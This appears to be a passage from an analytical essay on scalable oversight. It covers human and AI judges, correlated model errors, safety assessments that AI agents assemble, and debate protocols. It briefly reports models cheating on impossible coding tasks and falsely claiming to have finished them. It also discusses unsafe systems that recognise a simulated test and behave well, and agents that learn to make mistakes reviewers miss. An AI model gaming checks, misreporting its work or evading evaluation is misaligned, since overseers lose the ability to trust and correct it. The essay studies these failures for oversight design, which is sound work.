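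In another case, Gemini could identify a Danish film director from the birth years of two other people, but raters saw only its subquestions and some of its subanswers. Three raters each started from a different person Gemini had suggested, and each arrived at a different wrong director. One had seen the right name in the first round but later reasoned that it was wrong. A judge who had seen Gemini's final answer could have accepted it.

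An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), found that giving people subtasks helped them with factual questions and reading comprehension but not with detecting deception. Shi and colleagues explain that the subtasks focused on what a conversation was about and left out whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. Their version therefore told raters why each subtask mattered, and this change may explain its small gain on deceptive messages.

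Recchia and colleagues tried part-by-part checking with a model as the judge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet split a question and its answer into short factual claims, and an automated system searched the web for support for each claim. Claude then saw the question again with the results and gave a final verdict. This was no more accurate than asking a model the question directly. The checks may still have been useful, because Claude could have ignored them or weighed them badly in its final verdict. To find out whether the checks or the final verdict limited accuracy, an experiment would need to have the same judges grade the same answers once in parts and once as a whole, and combine the grades for the parts by a fixed rule.

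### When two stronger advisers agree

Some schemes avoid the problem of a weak judge by giving her little to decide. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) assumes that a judge almost never vetoes an answer on which two stronger consultants agree. Her detection rate and false rejection rate on those answers are therefore both close to zero, and her limits matter only where the consultants disagree.

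This assumption is doubtful as a description of people. Participants in Recchia and colleagues' first experiment gave a different answer from the model's about 23% of the time, although they knew little about the subject matter and knew that the model was usually right. People may defer more to two advisers than to one, but the experiment did not test this. The assumption is easier to defend as a rule that a designer imposes on the judge, and its value then depends on how often both consultants are wrong.

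In Shi and colleagues' data, the consultants Sonnet and Gemini were both right on 57.0% of the test items and both wrong on 25.1%, and only one was right on the other 17.9%. As a rough estimate, if all the questions had been yes-or-no, the two would have agreed on 82.1% of them, and about 31% of the answers they agreed on would have been wrong. A judge who settled every disagreement correctly could not raise total accuracy above 74.9%.

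The published totals imply that unaided people were right on between 4.2% and 12.1% of all items when Sonnet and Gemini were both wrong. The agreement rule would lose all of these corrections. But it would also stop people from spoiling answers that both models got right, which they would have done on between 5.6% and 13.5% of all items. The two shares add up to 17.7%, so a high figure for one means a low figure for the other. Letting people overrule the models when the two models agreed could therefore have raised accuracy by up to 6.5 points or lowered it by up to 9.3.

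Accepting answers on which the consultants agree becomes safer as they improve, but only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each is right on 95% of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are unrelated, about one in 360 of the answers they agree on is wrong. If their errors are as strongly correlated as Sonnet's and Gemini's, about one in 31 is wrong. Even then, overruling them would help only if the judge rejected wrong answers at about 30 times the rate it rejected right ones. Accepting agreed answers may therefore be better than letting a weak judge overrule them, but it would still leave more than ten times as many undetected errors as a designer who assumed unrelated errors would expect.

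Agreement among copies of the same model is even weaker evidence. When three people all gave one answer and Sonnet gave a different one all five times, Shi and colleagues' consistency rule favoured Sonnet's. On unsafe tasks for the household robot, this tie-break discarded the people's correct refusals in 39 cases where Sonnet had approved the task.

Training could make such agreement more common. If consultants earned a reward whenever the judge accepted their answer, and the judge accepted whatever they agreed on, they could earn it by agreeing on an easy wrong answer. The judge's verdicts would not reveal the error, because she would have had no disagreement to examine. The designer could look for such errors by having experts check a random sample of the agreed answers.

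## Safety assessments assembled by AI agents, and a limit on how often a judge may be wrong

Experts can check a sample of answers only if they can recognise a right one. They may not be able to when the question is whether a new AI agent is safe to deploy, which is the case that Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) consider. In the plan they examine, the current generation of agents does much of the research on the next one. People and agents combine the results into an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new agent is not scheming, that is, not covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If the estimate is high enough, the developer deploys the new agent, which then helps to assess its own successor.

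Each piece of research is a subanswer, the assessment is the assembled answer, and the people who decide on deployment hold the veto. Bowkis and colleagues set aside possible sabotage by the agents and argue that even well-meant research could add up to a convincing assessment that is badly wrong.

### Questions that stay hard after splitting

Bowkis and colleagues call a task crisp if people can verify success and experts reliably agree on the right answer, as with a mathematical proof. A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria for success. Recognising a bus in a photograph is fuzzy because it is hard to specify exactly what makes something a bus, but people do it well. On a "hard-to-supervise fuzzy task", the criteria are unclear and human judgement is also systematically flawed.

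Safety research contains many such tasks because nobody can safely put an agent in a position to do serious harm and watch what it does. Researchers instead rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on models they have trained to misbehave. Someone then has to judge how much a substitute reveals about the real agent.

Splitting the question does not remove this judgement. "Is the new agent scheming?" might become questions about separate experiments, including how relevant a particular misbehaving model is to the new agent. A reviewer could split that question again, into whether the two models had similar training or abilities. She would still have to decide how much each difference matters, and a mistake there could invalidate every assessment that relies on the experiment.

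For splitting to help, Bowkis and colleagues require each part to be easier to judge than the whole. This condition may be too weak when the conclusion needs every part. If errors were independent, a reviewer who judges whole assessments correctly 70% of the time would have to judge each of ten necessary parts correctly about 96.5% of the time to do equally well. Researchers could test whether the parts are that much easier by using tasks that are easy for a specialist and hard for everyone else, as Bowkis and colleagues propose. The specialist would supply the right answers, and the others would try to reach them with and without splitting.

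### Five studies that share a flaw

Reliable parts can produce an unreliable whole if someone combines them badly. In an invented example, a developer thinks a new system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, then commissions five studies. A safe system would pass every study, while an unsafe one would have a 30% chance of passing each. The new system passes all five.

If the studies were independent, an unsafe system would pass all five only 0.24% of the time (0.3^5), and the chance that this system is unsafe would be about 1 in 400. But all five studies use the same simulated office. A fifth of unsafe systems recognise it as a simulation and behave well throughout, and the rest have a 12.5% chance of passing each study. Unsafe systems still pass each study 30% of the time, but they now pass all five 20% of the time, so the chance that this system is unsafe is 1 in 6, or about 17%. One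 study alone would have left it at 23%, so the other four added little evidence.

Someone who checked each study separately would find its reported error rate correct. A reviewer who found 1 in 400 too good to be true would be right to refuse the assessment, but she would do better to ask what the studies have in common. That question is a local check on whether the subanswers fit together, and the researchers would learn from it what to change.

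She may not find the connection. Bowkis and colleagues trace shared errors to the agents' common training, the reviewers' common biases and the assumptions of the field, and expect some of them to go unnoticed. They add that groups of papers can depend on one another even when no two of them do. For example, if someone tosses two coins and records whether they match, knowing any one of the three results gives no information about another, but any two determine the third. Papers can also start to fail together. If a new agent learned to influence its own training, every study that assumed it could not would become unreliable at once.

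Adding AI reviewers helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two responses was better and compared the models' errors. They used the overlap in errors to calculate an effective number of independent judges, n / [1 + (n − 1)r], where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between two judges' errors.

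| Judges | Number | Average accuracy | Accuracy of majority vote | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models, with two prompts each | 10 | 63% | 60.3% | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 93.3% | 1.4 |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 6 | 89% | 90.0% | 1.9 |
| Those six and the five small models, with one prompt each | 11 | 78% | 91.5% | 3.8 |

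The first majority vote looks worse than its members partly because Hossain and colleagues counted ties as errors. The three judges in the second row come from different companies, but they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56. At that level, a panel of any size would be worth at most about 1.8 independent judges.

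The effective number measures how much information the judges provide about average error rates. Hossain and colleagues caution that it does not predict the accuracy of a majority vote. They also tested preferences between short responses, which are very different from safety assessments. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) provides similar evidence. It found that models' errors were more alike when the models were individually accurate, or shared a developer or a base architecture.

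With fewer pieces of evidence, reviewers have fewer connections to miss. A developer could have an agent choose a handful of key papers, but reviewers would then depend on its choice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent produce a few new pieces of research that capture the findings of a large collection, and scoring them by how well another agent can predict the collection's conclusions from them. A high score would mean that the short version preserves those conclusions, including any that rest on a shared mistake. But reviewers would have much less to read, so they might have a better chance of spotting the simulated office.

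### When agents learn what reviewers accept

Agents trained on reviewers' approval learn to avoid the mistakes that reviewers catch. An invented calculation illustrates how this can affect a veto. At first, of every 1,000 assessments, 800 are correct, 100 contain a mistake that reviewers catch 90% of the time, and 100 contain one they catch 10% of the time. Each round of training turns wrong assessments into correct ones in proportion to how often reviewers catch the mistake. Throughout, reviewers refuse 20% of the correct assessments.

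| | Before training | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong assessments per 1,000 | 200 | 100 | 82 |
| Detection rate | 50% | 18% | 11% |
| Accuracy without a veto | 80.0% | 90.0% | 91.8% |
| Accuracy of accepted assessments | 86.5% | 89.8% | 91.0% |

Training improves the assessments but makes the veto worse. After one round, reviewers refuse a larger share of right assessments than of wrong ones, so accuracy would be higher without the veto. This result depends on the false rejection rate staying fixed during training. If training also made right assessments more convincing, so that reviewers refused only 5% of them, the veto would still raise accuracy after one round, from 90.0% to 91.2%.

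The calculation may also overstate the benefit of training, because it assumes that agents replace a detectable mistake with a right answer, when they could replace it with a mistake that is harder to detect. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training pushes agents toward such mistakes, but they don't measure how strongly. They do cite developers' reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such tasks in 29% of samples. They say many errors of this kind are still fairly easy to catch, but that this could change as the tasks become harder to verify.

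The detection rate may fall for other reasons too. An agent might give a test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake, and a reviewer might not look for it. Agents can also produce far more research than people have time to read. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a list of open research problems, raises a related problem: an auditor who almost never sees anything wrong may struggle to stay attentive.

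A developer could keep the final veto out of training, so that agents were never rewarded for getting past it. Repeated submissions would still weaken it. If reviewers catch 80% of assessments that wrongly call a system safe, and judge each revision independently, they have a 67% chance of accepting at least one in five attempts. The developer would need to limit resubmissions or require new evidence each time.

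### When the two mistakes differ in cost

The case for a final veto is strongest when an acceptance is irreversible. Physicists could correct a wrong theory with a later experiment, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that a developer may not learn that an assessment was too optimistic until after deploying a dangerous agent. Each accepted agent also helps produce the evidence about the next one. If each acceptance had an independent 2% chance of being a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake in ten generations would be about 18%.

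Wrongly refusing a safe system causes delay, which may be much less serious than deploying an unsafe one. Accuracy counts the two mistakes equally, so it is the wrong test here. The test for withholding an answer, c > pf / [(1 − p)d], can account for the difference if c is the harm of deploying an unsafe system divided by the harm of refusing a safe one.

Suppose 1,000 assessments call a system safe, 990 of them correctly, and reviewers detect half of the wrong ones and refuse a fifth of the right ones. They refuse 198 safe systems and five unsafe ones. The table gives the total harm, measured in wrongful refusals:

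| Harm of deploying one unsafe system | Accept every system | Use the reviewers' veto | Refuse every system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 248 | 990 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 698 | 990 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 5,198 | 990 |

The reviewers' veto is better than accepting everything when c is above about 40, although it lowers the number of correct decisions. It also has to be better than refusing everything, which is true only when c is below about 158. Above that, the reviewers' approval is too weak a reason to deploy. At a c of 1,000, deploying what they approved would make sense only if they detected more than 92% of the unsafe systems without refusing more of the safe ones than they do now.

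High stakes therefore justify refusing more often, but they don't make a poor judge useful. If training had cut the detection rate to 18% and the false rejection rate was still 20%, the veto would not be the best of the three rules for any value of c. The developer would have to accept everything, refuse everything or find better evidence. Refusing everything also has a drawback, because it causes delay, which would be worse if the refused system could have prevented harm.

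Setting separate limits for the two kinds of mistake removes the need to assign c a value. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, a review qualifies only if it keeps the chance of accepting a false claim below one limit and the chance of rejecting a true claim below another. Adding checks makes the first limit easier to meet and the second harder, because each check is another chance to fail a true claim by mistake. If a false claim passes each check at most half the time, seven checks bring its chance of acceptance below 1%, and 20 checks bring it below one in a million. If reviewers wrongly fail a true claim on 2% of checks, they reject 13% of true claims with seven checks and 33% with 20.

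This calculation requires each new check to have the same chance of exposing a false claim that has passed all the earlier ones. The five studies don't meet this requirement, because an unsafe system that has passed four of them has a 99.9% chance of passing the fifth.

### Letting an opponent overrule the judge, within a limit

Debate gives the judge smaller questions to decide, but she may get those wrong too. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines an argument that debate could train a system to be honest, and one of its assumptions is that human judgements reward correct answers reliably enough. Recchia and colleagues found confirmation bias, which is one reason to doubt this assumption. Prover-estimator debate does not correct for such errors.

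Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposes a way to allow for it. He treats debate as a shortcut through a huge tree of questions, with people answering the ones at the bottom. If those people are systematically wrong, the whole tree can give an unsafe answer, and a debate that followed the tree faithfully would reach the same one. He therefore assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε (epsilon) of questions, without assuming anything about which ones. In the debate, Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it under an extra rule:

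1. Bob chooses a classifier, which marks the questions on which he may overrule the judge.
2. The classifier may mark at most a fraction ε of the questions in an agreed distribution.
3. If the debate puts a marked question to the judge, Bob may replace her answer with any answer he likes.

Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely questions and ε is 0.1%, so Bob can mark ten. If Alice's claim depends on one decisive experiment, Bob marks the question of whether that experiment is sound, changes the answer and wins. If the claim depends on a majority of 99 papers, and the judge finds that 66 support it, Bob would have to change 17 rulings but can change at most ten, so Alice wins.

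The rule protects against the judge's mistakes because, if she is wrong on at most ten questions, Bob could mark exactly those and correct them. An argument that survives every set of questions he could mark survives this one, so its conclusion also follows from the right answers. Irving concludes that, if both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that is robust to an ε-fraction of errors.

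Errors don't have to be independent either. If the assessment uses the five studies, Bob can use five of his ten changes on the realism of the simulated office and remove all five studies together. But the limit is on the number of rulings affected, so a single prejudice that affected 50 rulings would exceed it.

This means Bob can't reject the conclusion at all and can change only a few of the judge's rulings on smaller questions, whereas the water authority's director can reject any number of reports. As in prover-estimator debate, the drawback is that Alice loses when she is right but has only a fragile argument. For a safety assessment, that usually means a delay.

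*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) describes a protocol in which a debater can object that an argument is fragile. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob either shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or picks a subclaim for further debate. Suppose Alice says that two-thirds of the papers support her, when most do not. If Bob picks at random from the papers she counted, he has at least a one-in-four chance of finding one that doesn't support her, by the same arithmetic as in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' drug example. If she claims only 50 out of 99, there may be only one such paper to find, so he objects that her conclusion is too sensitive.

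Bob must support his objection with a demonstration that others can check, which a holistic veto doesn't require. Li and colleagues prove that honesty is the best strategy for both debaters on every individual question, whatever the other debater does, whereas the guarantee for prover-estimator debate holds only on average. But they treat the human judgements at the bottom of the decomposition as correct, so their rule catches Alice's false subclaims but not false rulings by the judge, which Irving's rule addresses.

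### Which questions count towards the limit

"Wrong on at most 0.1% of questions" has no definite meaning until someone specifies which questions. Irving describes both a natural distribution, such as the questions people normally receive, and the set of questions that trained debaters actually put to the judge. These may be very different.

A judge who is wrong on 1,000 strange questions in an ordinary mix of a million has an error rate of 0.1%. If debaters learn to steer half of their debates towards those 1,000, she will be wrong in at least half of the debates. The 0.1% rate would still be accurate for the ordinary mix, but nobody could predict these failures from it. UK AISI's research agenda describes a similar worst case, in which the average failure rate is low but an advanced model can strategically control where the failures occur.

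Researchers can observe the second distribution by recording the questions the trained debaters ask, but they may not know the natural distribution. The limit on the judge's errors remains an assumption in both cases, because knowing the questions does not establish how often she answers them wrong.

Bob's classifier is also far too large to write out, because it has to give a verdict on every possible question. Irving proposes saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, after Bob has seen the main question. Anyone who wants to know whether Bob may overrule the judge on a smaller question asks Cliff, and resets him to the saved state each time. This keeps Bob from changing his choice during the debate. Before the debate starts, the designers ask Cliff random questions to make sure he doesn't let Bob overrule the judge on too many. No person has to answer these questions, so the check could take little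 effort, though telling a rate of 0.1% from 0.2% would take thousands of them.

Irving says it could be very hard for Cliff to work out in advance which rulings to attack anywhere in the tree. Building Cliff gradually during the debate might help, but different branches can lead to the same question, and Irving doesn't know how to divide the limit between them. His intuition, which he isn't confident in, is that something useful remains true for debaters with limited computing power.

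### Wei Dai's two objections

Dai asked how anyone could choose ε. Irving wants assumptions about people to be verifiable by experiment, but many of the questions a judge would face have no known answers to check hers against.

Irving replied that there are roughly two options. One is to spend more, for example on larger teams with more expertise and time, which sometimes produces more accurate answers. If designers also know the distribution of questions, which he says is hard to know, the answers give them some information about ε. But a careful team may share the judge's mistakes. If she is wrong on 5% of questions, and the team is wrong on three-fifths of those and no others, comparing their answers reveals an error rate of only 2%.

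Designers can also raise ε until the system stops making progress on the work they need, then lower it slightly. Irving says this option "isn't amazing". It protects against the judge's errors only as far as the work allows, which may not be enough. Roger Dearnaley, another commenter, questioned using such a simple model of error at all. He argued that tired people make mostly random mistakes while manipulated people make predictable ones, and that a system that relies on human feedback should account for the difference.

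Dai's other objection is about which questions have arguments that could survive Bob's changes. He compared the judge to an imaginary device that can determine whether any computer program will eventually stop, a problem that no ordinary program can solve in general. In his analogy, Alice and Bob debate whether one particular program stops. Only a tiny fraction of all possible programs are relevant to it, so Bob can mark every question about them and stay within his limit. Alice will probably lose unless she can prove the answer without the device. Dai said he was not sure how relevant the analogy was, and Irving did not address it in his reply.

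Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, are more hopeful about robustness, although their method uses one AI system instead of two debaters. They suggest that designers can often make a task robust by rephrasing a question or taking the majority answer from several people. This works against scattered errors. If three people are each wrong 10% of the time, their majority is wrong 2.8% of the time when their errors are independent, but still 10% of the time when they all make the same mistakes. The suggestion also does little to answer Dai's objection, because Bob could mark the rephrased questions too if they remained a tiny share of the total.

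The example of the 99 papers has the same weakness. Alice's two-thirds majority survived when Bob could mark ten of the 10,000 questions. If ε is 1%, he can mark 100, which is enough to cover every paper, so no majority is large enough. Designers could prevent this by measuring ε only on the questions about those 99 papers. Bob would then need an ε of about 17% to defeat her. But designers would have to assume that the judge is reliable on those particular questions, which is much harder to justify than a low error rate across all 10,000.
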